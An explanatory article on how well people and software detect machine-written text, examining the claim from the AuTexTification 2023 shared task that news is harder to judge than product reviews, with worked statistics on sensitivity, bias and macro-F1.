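# Why people struggle to detect machine-written text, and whether news is harder to judge than product reviews

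## What does it mean to detect machine-written text?

Detecting machine-written text means deciding, from the words alone, whether a person or a language model wrote a passage. A language model is software that has learned from a very large body of text which words tend to follow which. Programs called automatic detectors do this at scale. People also do it unaided, as when a shopper doubts a five-star review or an editor doubts a submitted story. Researchers have tested people on many kinds of text, or domains, and a small 2023 study suggested that news is harder to judge than product reviews. Whether that is right depends partly on what experimenters ask people to do and how they score the answers.

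### How a language model produces an article or a review

A language model calculates a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that could come next, given the text so far. A separate rule picks one, the program adds it to the text, and the calculation starts again. *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled* (Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues, 2019) compares several such rules. One draws from the whole vocabulary in proportion to the probabilities. Another draws only from the forty most likely candidates, which avoids odd choices but makes the text use common words more often.

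Experimenters can generate a news article by giving a model an opening to continue. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3 three sample articles, then the headline and first sentence of a real local story to continue. Newer experiments tend to use instructions. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) used one model to extract the names, places, dates and numbers from a local newspaper article, and a second model, GPT-5.4, to write a new article of the same length containing all of them. Either method also works for product reviews. The model can continue the first words of a real review or follow a request that names the product, the star rating and the length.

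Detection results vary a good deal. Schnell (2026) notes in *Who Wrote This?* that even a single model's output changes with its version, the prompt, the sampling settings and any later revision. When Clark and colleagues used the same openings with two models, judges were right 57.9% of the time on the older GPT-2 and 49.9% on GPT-3. Length also matters. For two of the sampling rules that Ippolito and colleagues tried, a trained classifier's accuracy rose from 55% on the shortest excerpts to about 81% on excerpts of 192 word pieces. A detection score therefore applies to a particular model, prompt and length, and may not carry over to others.

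Text written partly by a person and partly by a model is hard to label. In *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026) recorded 99 people as they wrote more than 350 texts, most of them with a model that could continue or revise a passage. Definitions in the field differ on whether such texts should get one label each or be labeled sentence by sentence. The term "machine-generated" is clear if it covers only text that a model produced and no person edited.

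### Single texts and pairs

In a single-text task, the judge reads one passage and decides whether a person or a machine wrote it. Clark and colleagues showed each judge five passages, one at a time, and asked for a rating of each on a four-point scale from "definitely human-written" to "definitely machine-generated". They then reduced the ratings to two answers, human or machine.

In a paired task, the judge sees a human text and a machine text together and picks one. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, gave 3,824 people a task of this kind. Each person read a short story about a situation such as a deception or a misunderstanding, then two correct answers to a question about it, one from a person and one from GPT-4 or GPT-5. Half the judges had to pick the human answer and half the machine answer.

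A task with two possible answers is not necessarily paired, though Georgeson warns in *Sensitivity and Bias* that researchers often think it is. In a paired task, the judge sees two texts and only has to decide which is more suspicious. When the judge sees one text and must call it "human" or "machine", they have to decide how suspicious a text must be to count as machine-written.

### How to score a judge

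The detection rate, H, is the share of machine-generated texts that the judge calls machine-generated. The false alarm rate, F, is the share of human texts that the judge wrongly calls machine-generated. If half the texts come from each source, the share of correct answers is

accuracy = 1/2 + (H − F)/2.

Guessing gives 50% accuracy, the chance level, and so does answering "human" every time, since H and F are then both zero. Favouring one answer is called response bias, and it is common. In the GPT-3 experiments of Clark and colleagues, about two thirds of all answers were "human", although only half the texts were human-written.

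Signal detection theory, which psychologists first applied to studies of perception, separates this habit from the ability to tell the sources apart. It assumes that each text leaves the judge with an impression of how machine-like it is, and that the judge answers "machine" when the impression passes a cut-off. Impressions of human texts form one bell curve and impressions of machine texts another. Sensitivity is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations:

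d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate).

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(40%) is −0.25. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives a companion measure for bias, c = −[z(H) + z(F)]/2. When the task is to detect machine text, a positive c means the reader leans towards answering "human".

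Suppose two judges each read 100 human reviews and 100 machine-generated ones.

| | Trusting judge | Suspicious judge |
|---|---|---|
| Machine texts called "machine" | 40 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Human texts called "machine" | 20 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Bias, c | +0.55 | −0.55 |
| Macro-F1 | 58% | 58% |

The two judges are equally accurate and equally sensitive, but the trusting one misses 60 machine texts, while the suspicious one labels 60 human texts as machine-written. Judged by detection rate alone, the suspicious judge would seem twice as good. Bias also slightly lowers both judges' accuracy, which would be about 62% at the same sensitivity if their cut-off were in the middle.

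The effect can be much larger. Laubrock asked four commercial models to label short German chat messages, and none of them labelled more than 16% of the machine-generated ones as AI. Yet given one human and one machine-generated message, the confidence ratings of one model, Claude Opus 4.6, would have picked out the machine-generated one 69% to 90% of the time, depending on the prompt. That model had a severe bias but decent sensitivity. Bias cannot produce a d′ well below zero, as Laubrock notes, because moving the cut-off affects all texts alike. A judge with such a score must be treating signs of machine writing as signs of human writing, and vice versa, although small negative values can also arise by chance.

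Macro-F1, a common measure in computer science, needs more caution. For the answer "machine", precision is the share of "machine" answers that are right, and recall is the detection rate. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "machine" and "human". The trusting judge has an F1 of 50% for "machine" and 67% for "human", which gives a macro-F1 of 58%.

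Guessing gives a macro-F1 of 50% only if the shares of "machine" and "human" answers match the shares of machine-written and human-written texts, as Opitz (2024) shows in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*. On a balanced set, someone who guesses "machine" a quarter of the time can expect about 47%, and someone who never says "machine" gets 33%, although both have an accuracy of 50%. A macro-F1 below 50% may therefore result from biased guessing alone. Opitz also found a second formula in use under the same name, the harmonic mean of average precision and average recall, which can differ from the first by up to 50 percentage points.

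### Why scores on pairs look better

The same reader should score higher on pairs than on single texts. If the reader has no bias and the two bell curves have equal width, the best cut-off for single texts lies halfway between the curves, d′/2 from the centre of each. Accuracy is then Φ(d′/2), where Φ turns a position on the bell curve back into a proportion. With pairs, the reader compares two impressions. The difference between them averages d′, but its standard deviation is √2 instead of 1 because both impressions vary, so accuracy is Φ(d′/√2).

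For d′ = 1, this gives an accuracy of about 69% on single texts and 76% on pairs. For d′ = 2, it gives 84% and 92%. If readers score 69% on single news articles in one experiment and 76% on pairs of reviews in another, they may be equally able to detect machine-written text in both.

Published values of d′ need the same care because they can be on different scales. For pairs of texts, Georgeson's formula divides the difference in z-values by √2, which puts d′ on the same scale as for single texts. Zhao and colleagues don't divide by √2, so their d′ of 1.36 for people picking out the GPT-4 answer corresponds to roughly 0.96 on the single-text scale.

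The conversion assumes that sensitivity stays the same when the task changes. Lesmes, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds*, found close agreement between tasks for faint visual signals, but the assumption may hold less well for prose. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, people judging the GPT-5 answers had an undivided d′ of 0.77 when they had to pick the machine's answer and only 0.27 when they had to pick the human's, though the pairs were the same and one choice determines the other. Using pairs doesn't remove every bias either. GPT-4, as a judge, strongly favoured whichever answer came first. The formulas are good enough to prevent a naive comparison, but I would not rely on them for differences of a few percentage points.

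### The best that any judge could do

Schnell imagines two lotteries, one that draws from everything people might write for some purpose and one that draws from everything a model might produce. A judge sees a text drawn from one of them without knowing which. An ideal judge would know the probability of every text in both lotteries and choose the lottery in which this text is more likely. Even this judge would be wrong whenever the text came from the other lottery.

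The total variation distance, TV, measures how far the lotteries differ. It is half the sum, over all possible texts, of the gaps between the two probabilities. It equals 0 if the lotteries are identical and 1 if no text could come from both. A judge's detection rate can exceed the false alarm rate by at most TV, a result that *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) takes from earlier work. Putting this into the formula for accuracy gives the ceiling for single texts when each source supplies half of them:

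accuracy ≤ 1/2 + TV/2.

In a simple example with only three possible reviews, the model produces them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, and people write them 20%, 30% and 50% of the time. The gaps are 40, 0 and 40 points, so TV, which is half their sum, is 0.4 and the ceiling on accuracy is 70%. The ideal judge calls the first review "machine" and the third "human", and can only guess on the second. The limit is higher when the judge sees a pair, one machine-written and one human-written. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) quotes a formula for that limit, 1/2 + TV − TV²/2, which gives 82% here.

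Nobody can calculate TV for real news or reviews, because nobody knows the probability of every possible text. Still, the ceiling falls as a model's output gets closer to human writing, and it can rise with more text. Chakraborty and colleagues show that TV approaches 1 as the number of independent samples from one source grows, provided the sources differ at all. For a single text, Schnell claims only that extra length cannot make the ideal judge worse, and it may not reduce the error to zero. A short review is not comparable to a large set of independent samples, because its sentences depend on one another.

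Human readers may fall far short of the best possible accuracy because they don't know how likely a person or a model is to produce a given text, and they don't notice every difference between the two kinds of writing. When Ippolito and colleagues restricted GPT-2 to the 40 most likely candidates for each next word piece, the 500 most common word pieces made up as much as 80% of its output. In human text, it took at least 1,100 to reach the same share. A classifier can easily detect this pattern, and theirs was 88% accurate on the longest excerpts, compared with 64% for people. With unrestricted sampling, the gap narrowed to 79% for the classifier and 71% for people, because the model made more of the odd word choices that readers notice.

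The same thing happens with much newer models. Zhao and colleagues fed twelve simple features, including length, punctuation and typing errors, into a basic statistical model, which separated human answers from GPT-4's with 98% accuracy and from GPT-5's with 93%. People did far worse on the GPT-5 pairs, partly because they still treated length as a clue, which had worked for GPT-4 but no longer worked for GPT-5. GPT-5 itself, judging the same pairs, had an undivided d′ of about 2. So even when readers perform at chance level, the two kinds of text may still be distinguishable.

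### Authorship, truth and honesty

Who wrote a text, whether it is true and whether it is honest are separate questions. A reporter can get a date wrong, and a model given accurate facts can write an accurate story. A text is honest if it reflects what the person presenting it believes or has experienced. A shop owner who poses as a customer to praise his own kettle has written a dishonest review, even if what he says about it is true. If a customer asks a model to word her real complaint, the review is machine-generated but still honest.

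Laubrock tested language models on all three questions, using separate materials for authorship, the truth of statements and the genuineness of hotel reviews. The training that turns a raw model into an assistant made the models worse, on average, at judging authorship, but it corrected several models' answers about whether negated statements were true. *Modeling Human Responses to Multimodal AI Content* (2025) reports an experiment with human readers, using social media posts that were human-made or AI-generated, and real or fake. Readers were more receptive to the human-made posts whether or not the content was real.

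Detecting machine-written text does not establish whether the use of AI broke any rules. Dycke and colleagues separate the factual question of a text's history from the policy question of whether that history is acceptable, and Schnell notes that a student can be the true author of an essay and still have used forbidden help. Even a reader with a perfect score on a detection task would learn only who produced the words. An editor who wants to keep out false stories still has to check the facts, and a marketplace that wants to keep out paid praise still has to check the purchase.

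## Where does the claim that news is harder than reviews come from?

The claim comes from a side experiment in AuTexTification, a shared task, or contest, in which the organisers published data, teams built programs for the same problem, and the organisers ranked the results. *Overview of AuTexTification at IberLEF 2023* (Sarvazyan, González and colleagues, 2023) reports that 36 teams submitted 175 sets of answers. In one part of the contest, the programs had to tell human-written from machine-generated text in English and Spanish. To find out how hard this was for people, the organisers gave a small sample of the texts to five men.

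The men judged news and reviews because of how the contest was designed. Teams trained their programs on tweets, how-to articles and legal documents, and the organisers tested the programs on news and reviews to see how well they handled unfamiliar kinds of text. The organisers took the men's sample from that test set. They wanted to measure how hard the task was, and the gap between news and reviews appeared in the results.

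### How the organisers made the texts

The organisers split each human text into an opening and a continuation. They gave the opening to a language model, sometimes preceded by a short prompt that set the topic, and the model wrote its own continuation. Judges and programs then saw either the human continuation or the model's, without the opening. In the organisers' example, the text is two sentences about the weather in Valencia. The model receives the first sentence, and the second becomes the human sample.

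They capped the model's output at 70 tokens (words or pieces of words) for reviews and 100 for news, close to the median length of the human texts. Then they trimmed the two continuations of each opening to roughly the length of the shorter one, so that length would not help identify the machine-written text. As a result, samples can begin partway through a story and end mid-sentence. *I've Seen Things You Machines Wouldn't Believe* (Przybyła, Duran-Silva and Egea-Gómez, 2023) includes human examples from the training data that stop at "in the Official" and "Add the lemon zest". Someone judging news therefore saw about a paragraph, without the opening, and could not check whether the story stayed on its subject.

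The English news came from XSum, a collection of BBC articles, and the English reviews from Amazon. For Spanish, the organisers took news from MLSUM and XLSum, and reviews from COAH, which covers hotels, and COAR, which covers restaurants. Only the English reviews were product reviews, so the Spanish results provide little evidence about how people judge product reviews.

Six models generated the machine texts for the contest. Three were versions of GPT-3, the largest of which had 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The other three were from BLOOM, a family of multilingual models, and had 1.7, 3 and 7.1 billion parameters. The five men saw only BLOOM texts. Sarvazyan and colleagues had tuned the sampling settings until the output looked realistic to two of them, but the BLOOM models were still small, and the organisers assembled the data before GPT-4 came out.

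### Five readers and forty texts

All five judges were between 25 and 35 years old. Four were native speakers of Spanish and one of Italian, and all had advanced English. Two had created the dataset and studied hundreds of its texts. The other three were new to the task but were not typical members of the general public. Sarvazyan (2023) thanks them in the acknowledgements of his master's thesis, *Machine-Generated Text Detection and Attribution*, along with the rest of the research team at Symanto, the language-technology company where he worked.

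Each man judged the same 40 texts, half news and half reviews, of which 20 were written by humans and 20 by machines. The organisers write that they drew the texts from the test set "both for English and Spanish", which could mean 40 in each language or 40 altogether. Forty in each language fits better, because six machine texts came from each of the two smaller BLOOM models and eight from the largest. Those numbers divide evenly between two domains, but six does not divide evenly among two domains in two languages. If there were 40 in each language, each man judged 20 news texts and 20 reviews per language, rather than ten of each.

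The organisers scored the answers by macro-F1 and plotted each man's scores as bars without printing the values. In both languages the average was close to the random baseline of 50. Most of the men scored below the baseline on news, but they typically scored above it on reviews, especially in English. The Italian did better in English than in Spanish, in which he was not proficient. The two men who had built the dataset did not do noticeably better than the other three, but with so few people, only a very large advantage would have been detectable.

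The men followed no systematic method. Some said that the machine reviews seemed generic and covered many general aspects in short sentences, while the human reviews focused on a few concrete ones. Sarvazyan prints two English reviews from the test set that fit this description. The machine-generated one repeats the phrase "This is a good product" and describes the product as durable and easy to install, but never identifies it. The human reviewer complains that a coffee grinder has thin plastic strips that break and a grind selector that is "just a gimmick".

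He chose these extreme cases because nearly all the programs got them right. The organisers do not report how many of the men made the remark about generic reviews, or whether those who did scored higher. The remark is only some judges' impression, and whether concrete detail is a reliable clue needs a separate test. The organisers report no comparable impressions for news.

### What twenty texts can show

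Suppose each man judged 20 texts per domain in each language. Someone who guesses by flipping a coin would get between 6 and 14 right about 96% of the time, so any accuracy from 30% to 70% is compatible with guessing. A judge with real ability could also score in that range, since someone who is right 65% of the time in the long run would get more than 14 right in only about a quarter of such tests. With ten texts, a guesser would get between 2 and 8 right about 98% of the time.

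The claim compares two scores, and the difference between two scores is noisier than either score alone. If someone guesses on 20 news texts and 20 reviews, the standard error of the difference is √(0.25/20 + 0.25/20), or about 16 percentage points. One man would therefore have to score about 31 points higher on reviews than on news before chance became an unlikely explanation.

Pooling the five men's answers helps less than their number suggests, because all five read the same texts. If a real news report happens to sound mechanical, several of them will probably get it wrong. Together they gave 100 answers per domain in each language, and a gap of 14 points would be enough if those answers were independent. The usual correction divides the number of answers by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of judges and ρ is the correlation between two judges' results on the same text. If ρ were 0.3,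 the 100 answers would be equivalent to about 45 independent ones, and the gap would have to reach 21 points. If all five always agreed, the 100 answers would be equivalent to the 20 given by one man.

A single text can make news seem harder to judge than it is. The test set contains a human-written news item in which Police Scotland describe a death as unexplained but not suspicious. According to Sarvazyan, all 71 English submissions labelled it machine-generated. If people made the same mistake as these programs, one such text in a set of 20 would lower every judge's accuracy by five percentage points.

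Larger samples were feasible at the time. *Findings of the The RuATD Shared Task 2022 on Artificial Text Detection* (2022) describes a similar contest in Russian, whose organisers measured human performance on balanced subsets of 2,500 texts. They used only crowd workers who had first got at least 80% of a training set right, and these workers scored about 0.67. Someone guessing on 2,500 texts would score between 48% and 52% about 95% of the time.

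Sarvazyan and colleagues called their experiment small-scale, wrote only that news "seems" more difficult, and left the human results out of the abstract and the conclusions.

### How to score below the baseline by guessing

Scores below the baseline on news might suggest that the men took signs of machine writing for signs of human writing, but biased guessing can also push macro-F1 below 50%. On a balanced set, the score depends on two quantities. One is d = H − F, the detection rate minus the false alarm rate, which is zero for a judge with no sensitivity. The other is b = H + F − 1, which is zero if half the answers are "machine" and −1 if all of them are "human". Putting both into the definition of macro-F1 gives

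macro-F1 = [2(1 + d) − b²] / (4 − b²).

Even a judge with some real ability can score below 50%, which happens whenever d is smaller than b²/4. The judges below each read ten human-written and ten machine-generated texts.

| Judge | Machine texts called "machine" | Human texts called "machine" | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses evenly | 5 | 5 | 50% | 50% |
| Guesses, 80% "human" | 2 | 2 | 50% | 45% |
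| Always answers "human" | 0 | 0 | 50% | 33% |
| Slight ability, strong bias | 2 | 1 | 55% | 49% |
| Reads the signs backwards | 4 | 6 | 40% | 40% |

Only the last judge has reversed the clues, yet two of the others score within five points of that judge or lower. Telling these judges apart requires the detection rate and the false alarm rate, and the organisers give neither for the five men. A moderate bias alone would not have lowered a score much, since a guesser who answered "human" two thirds of the time, like Clark and colleagues' judges, would score about 49%.

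Bias and a small sample together make a score below 50% more likely. Someone who flips a fair coin to label each of ten human and ten machine-generated texts has a 53% chance of a macro-F1 below 50%, because even ten right answers out of 20 give a lower score unless exactly ten of the answers are "machine". For someone who guesses "human" 80% of the time, the chance is 72%. Among five people flipping fair coins independently, at least three will score below 50% in 55% of cases. So if most of a group of five do "worse than chance" on news, chance alone could explain it.

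Chance is less likely to produce the contrast with reviews. If five people guessed at random, most would score below the baseline on news and most above it on reviews about 19% of the time in a given language. This would happen in both languages about 3% of the time, or 7% if one also counts the opposite pattern, which would have been just as worth reporting. That is some evidence for a real gap, but it is weaker than the figures suggest because the review advantage was less clear in Spanish and the same men judged both languages.

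Even if the gap in macro-F1 is real, the scores alone can't show whether the men were worse at telling human from machine-written news or just more biased toward calling news human. If they found nearly all the news plausible and called most of it human, but divided the reviews more evenly, they would score lower on news even if they couldn't tell the sources apart in either domain. Later experiments with ordinary readers haven't found a dependable advantage on reviews either.

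### The same domains, judged by software

The programs in the contest were tested on the same two domains but with far more texts, 21,832 in English and 20,129 in Spanish. The best of them reached a macro-F1 of 80.91 in English and 70.77 in Spanish. In English, a baseline that counted short sequences of words and letters scored 65.78, higher than a fine-tuned language model at 57.10. The language model did better in Spanish, scoring 68.52 to the baseline's 62.40.

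The winning program, by Przybyła and colleagues, measured how predictable each text was. For English, they used four versions of GPT-2 to record the probability of every token, the probability of the most likely token at that position, and how uncertain the prediction was. They then trained a neural network on these measurements along with word frequencies, grammar checks and the output of another language model. On topics held out from the training data, the program scored 0.93 in English and 0.91 in Spanish. Its scores fell to 0.81 in English and 0.71 in Spanish on the contest's news and reviews, so part of the difficulty came from moving to new domains.

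The move lowered the programs' scores more on news than on reviews. Sarvazyan and colleagues plot the scores by domain without giving figures, and report that in both languages the average on news was below the random baseline. Only six of the 71 English submissions fell below that baseline on the two domains combined, so much of the programs' success must have come from reviews. News was harder for both people and software, and the software results are based on thousands of texts. This is the study's best support for the claim, and it suggests that the gap did not come only from the habits of five men or an unlucky choice of 40 texts.

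But macro-F1 is no easier to interpret for software than for people. The programs leaned towards "generated", so they caught most of the machine texts but mislabelled many human ones, including the Police Scotland report, which all of them got wrong. The formula above treats a bias towards "generated" exactly like a bias towards "human", so a program with a badly placed cut-off could score below 50% on news without mistaking signs of human writing for signs of machine writing, or the reverse. If the five men leaned towards "human", as judges in other experiments have, people and programs may have done badly on news for opposite reasons.

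The Spanish data also distort the comparison slightly, because machine texts made up 61% of the reviews but only 51% of the news. A program that can't tell machine text from human text and answers "generated" 80% of the time would score about 48% on those reviews and 45% on the news.

Sarvazyan reports one measurement that does not depend on anyone's cut-off. It is called MAUVE, and it scores how closely a collection of machine texts resembles a collection of human ones, from 0 to 1. The English score was 0.74 for news and 0.57 for reviews, so the machine-generated news was closer to its human counterpart. A smaller difference between human and machine texts would make news harder for any judge. However, the legal texts scored only 0.03, although Sarvazyan found little wrong with them when he read them, and he suspects that MAUVE penalises longer texts. If he is right and the news samples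 were longer than the reviews, the news score may be too low, and the true gap between news and reviews would be larger. The MAUVE comparison also covers all six models, whereas the five men read texts from only three.

More recent work on detectors partly supports the claim. *C-HAT-Bench* (2026) compares detectors on Chinese text by AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a random machine text as more machine-like than a random human one. News and literature were generally harder than other domains, and legal writing was the easiest. AUROC doesn't depend on the cut-off for calling a text machine-written, so a bias toward one answer cannot explain these differences.

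Reviews are not always easy for software, though. *Advacheck at GenAI Detection Task 1* (2024) describes the program that won a later English contest with a macro-F1 of 83.07. *GenAI Content Detection Task 1* (2025) reports that the programs in that contest had the most trouble with an unfamiliar collection that mixed game reviews with emails, blogs and speeches.

Training a detector on the domain it will judge removes most of the difficulty. In *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis* (2026), detectors trained this way were mostly about 99% accurate on both news and reviews. Machine-generated news evidently contains enough clues for a program trained on news to detect it. The AuTexTification programs were trained on tweets, how-to articles and legal documents, and much of what they learned did not carry over to news.

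## How well do ordinary readers do on news?

People with no special training usually score between 50% and 60% on news, slightly better than guessing. The studies behind this result had from dozens to several hundred readers, compared with five in AuTexTification. They confirm that news is hard to judge, but give little support to the idea that readers do worse than chance.

### From Grover to GPT-3

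The earliest of these experiments tested whether people trusted machine-written news, not whether they could recognise it. *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) introduced Grover, a model that writes an article to fit a given headline, date and news site. The researchers collected 100 articles of each of four kinds: real news, human-written propaganda, and Grover's versions of both. Three paid online workers rated each article from 1 to 3. Grover's news scored below the real news, but its propaganda scored 2.42 for trustworthiness, against 2.19 for the human-written propaganda.

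The workers rated whether an article read as if it came from a trustworthy source, which is largely a question of style. They did not have to say who wrote it. Grover's propaganda matched its headlines slightly less well than the originals did (2.64 against 2.85), so a closer match to the headline does not explain the workers' ratings.

In 2020 the developers of GPT-3 asked people directly whether a human or a machine had written news articles. They took 25 headlines and subtitles from the website newser.com and had models of different sizes write articles of about 200 words. For each model, about 80 Americans judged a mixture of real and generated articles. They could also answer "I don't know", which the developers excluded when calculating accuracy. To check that people were paying attention, the developers included a deliberately bad model that was small, had no headline to work from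 and chose its words more randomly.

| Source of the machine articles | Readers' accuracy |
|---|---|
| Deliberately bad model | 86% |
| 125 million parameters | 76% |
| 6.7 billion parameters | 60% |
| 13 billion parameters | 55% |
| 175 billion parameters (the full GPT-3) | 52% |

Readers' accuracy clearly fell as the models got larger, though not at every step. For the full GPT-3, the 95% confidence interval for accuracy ran from 49% to 54%, so readers may have been guessing. They were still trying, since they spent more time on articles from larger models.

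Longer articles did not help readers spot GPT-3's writing. The developers repeated the test with 12 Reuters stories and GPT-3 versions of about 500 words. Readers were right 88% of the time with the bad model and again 52% of the time with GPT-3.

Accuracy varied widely around these averages from article to article. Only 12% of answers were right for GPT-3's report on a split in the United Methodist Church. Even for the GPT-3 article that was easiest to detect, about the actor Joaquin Phoenix and his tuxedo, only 61% were right.

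Clark and colleagues compared news with stories and recipes, using 130 readers for each combination of model and domain. Each reader judged five passages of a little over 100 words.

| Domain | Accuracy with GPT-2 | Accuracy with GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 62% | 48% |
| News | 57% | 51% |
| Recipes | 55% | 50% |

With GPT-3, readers' scores did not differ significantly across the three domains. Each score is based on 650 answers, so the margin of error on a difference between two domains is at least five percentage points, and a smaller gap could have gone unnoticed. The experiment counts against the idea that news is unusually hard, but it did not include reviews, so it can't show whether they are easier.

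The readers had no shared idea of what to look for. Clark and colleagues classified 150 of the readers' explanations from the GPT-3 tests, and nearly half of the points concerned form, such as spelling, grammar and tone. Only a quarter concerned content. Readers disagreed about whether spelling mistakes, formality and clarity were signs of a machine or a person. Agreement between readers on the news articles was close to zero.

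Machine-written news is easier to recognise when it covers events that were not in the model's training data. Bogaert, Descampe and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic and Manual Detection of Generated News*, asked 30 people to judge ten articles a week for four weeks. Half the articles were real, and the smallest version of Grover wrote the rest. Some articles covered subjects from Grover's training data, and others covered later events, such as the Covid-19 pandemic and the 2020 explosion in Beirut.

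Readers were clearly more accurate on the later events. Three people read each article, and the majority called 68 of 100 articles "human" when the originals came from Grover's training data and Grover had all the details to work from, but only 55 of 100 when the events were new. Each set contained 50 human-written articles. One article that all three readers correctly identified as machine-written had a headline about a balloon crash in Texas but opened with an "International Space Station air ambulance".

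Four weeks of practice made no measurable difference, and neither did seeing the headline. The advantage on recent events may not hold for current models, because whoever generates an article can give the model the facts, as Laubrock did.

### Larger samples and other languages

*A Representative Study on Human Detection of Artificially Generated Media Across Countries* (Frank, Herbert and colleagues, 2023) provides the strongest evidence on ordinary readers. The study surveyed people in the United States, Germany and China in 2022 and kept 2,609 after quality checks. Each person judged one type of media (recordings, pictures or news), so roughly 870 people judged news. Each of them read 15 real articles from a major national news organisation and 15 that GPT-3 had written from real headlines and summaries, for a total of about 26,000 judgements.

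Average accuracy was 51.5% in the United States, 54.5% in Germany and 52.5% in China. Frank and colleagues suggest that German participants did slightly better because GPT-3 was trained on less German text and wrote German less well.

Italian readers' accuracy also depends on how well the model handles Italian. In *AI "News" Content Farms Are Easy to Make and Hard to Detect* (2024), native speakers were 64% accurate on articles from Llama 65B, an open model that the researchers had trained further to write Italian news. Models without that extra training sometimes switched to English mid-article, which readers recognised as a sign of a machine. Accuracy in one language may therefore be a poor guide to accuracy in another, even on the same task.

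### A large study with very few human texts

Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, report 2,318 judgements from 1,054 people on a website called JudgeGPT. Visitors read short news items from six language models or from human sources. They used one slider to rate whether a human or a machine had written each item and another to rate whether it was genuine. The average authorship ratings for human and machine items differed by 0.04 standard deviations (Cohen's d), which was not statistically significant. The researchers conclude that people cannot tell the two apart.

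That conclusion is too strong, because about 98% of the items were machine-written. If readers received items at random, only about 46 of the 2,318 judgements concerned human texts, which makes the margin of error on sensitivity (d) about ±0.29. An unbiased reader who is right 55% of the time has a d of about 0.25, so the researchers could easily have missed an ability as large as the one Frank and colleagues found in Germany.

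The figure of 0.04 also looks too small. Loth and colleagues report a t statistic of 0.87, and for two groups of sizes n₁ and n₂,

d = t × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂).

This gives 0.04 with two equal groups and 0.13 with 2,272 machine judgements and 46 human ones. The second figure is still compatible with no difference, but it is weaker evidence that the two kinds of text look the same.

The number of participants does not fit the rest of the report either. With 2,318 judgements from 1,054 people, the average is 2.2 each, yet Loth and colleagues state that everyone judged at least five items and that the median was 12. Together, that minimum and median would require nearly 9,000 judgements. Perhaps the 1,054 includes people who signed up but judged nothing, or the median describes only a smaller group who stayed.

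Two other papers from the same website suggest that *Can Humans Tell?* mixes figures from different versions of its data. Its test comparing the six models implies 2,355 judgements of machine texts, more than its stated total for all texts. *Interrupting the Chain* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), which reports 2,438 judgements from 504 people, lists sample sizes for six models that also add up to 2,355. Three correlations between readers' characteristics and their accuracy in *Can Humans Tell?* match, to two decimal places, those in *Eroding the Truth-Default* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), which had only 154 people and 918 judgements.

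The mismatch leaves the number of readers unknown, though it doesn't make them look better or worse at detection. If a few readers made most of the judgements, the margin of error is wider than 0.29. The three papers should also count as one body of evidence, not three confirmations.

Results vary even within news. *Eroding the Truth-Default* describes GPT-4's articles as far more human-like than any other model's, with an average score of 0.20 on a scale from 0 (human) to 1 (machine). The next most human-like model scored 0.44. In *Can Humans Tell?*, GPT-4 and five other models all scored between 0.44 and 0.55.

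The newest model on the website was GPT-4o, which is old by late 2026 standards. Newer models may well be harder to recognise, as GPT-5 was in Zhao and colleagues' experiment.

### What a news reader has to go on

News articles contain few traces of an individual writer. A newspaper's house style makes its reporters' writing more alike, and the conventions of reporting exclude their opinions and experiences. The most formulaic stories contain even fewer traces; *Understanding and Perception of Automated Text Generation among the Public* gives the example of weather forecasts, which leave little room for interpretation or creativity. A model that has learned these conventions can write in the same impersonal voice.

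Readers may treat a break with convention as a sign that a person wrote the text, but a machine can produce one too. Bogaert and colleagues report that all three people who read one Grover-generated article about Barack Obama's healthcare website judged it human-written, mainly because the writer seemed to express an opinion.

Names, quotations and figures look like the results of reporting, but a reader can't verify them from the text alone. Another Grover article named the same two reporters at the top and bottom, and all three of its readers took the match as proof of consistency. Its headline was about the explosions in Beirut, but the text was about Iranian nuclear talks in Rome.

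Factual errors could in principle expose a model that has no access to the facts, but only to a reader who knows the facts or looks them up. In *AI "News" Content Farms Are Easy to Make and Hard to Detect*, the researchers examined 100 machine-written Italian articles and found no obvious language problems in 46 of them. Some of the articles' factual errors were not apparent without further checking.

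Knowing the country a news story is about does not necessarily help readers judge whether it is true. Schlippe, Wölfel and Mabokela (2025), in *A Cross-Cultural Assessment of Human Ability to Detect LLM-Generated Fake News*, showed 89 people ten true stories about South Africa and ten false versions by GPT-4o. Readers rated each story from 1 (definitely fake) to 5 (definitely true). The averages below are calculated from the errors the researchers report.

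| Readers | True stories | False stories |
|---|---|---|
| South Africans | 3.41 | 3.49 |
| Other nationalities | 2.92 | 3.19 |

South Africans relied more on their local knowledge, while the others relied more on grammar and structure. The South Africans gave higher ratings to both true and false stories, so they were better at accepting the true ones but no better at telling the two apart.

Both groups wrongly rated the false stories slightly higher than the true ones. However, they were judging whether the stories were true, not who wrote them, and there were only ten stories of each kind. People did somewhat better at judging truth in *Have LLMs Reopened the Pandora's Box of AI-Generated Fake News?* (2025), where they were about 60% accurate on fake stories that other participants had written with language models.

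Readers also seem to suspect a machine more often when a story seems made up. In *Interrupting the Chain*, people identified 58.6% of the false machine-written items as machine-written, but only 44.6% of the true ones. Judging authorship this way fails when someone gives a model accurate facts.

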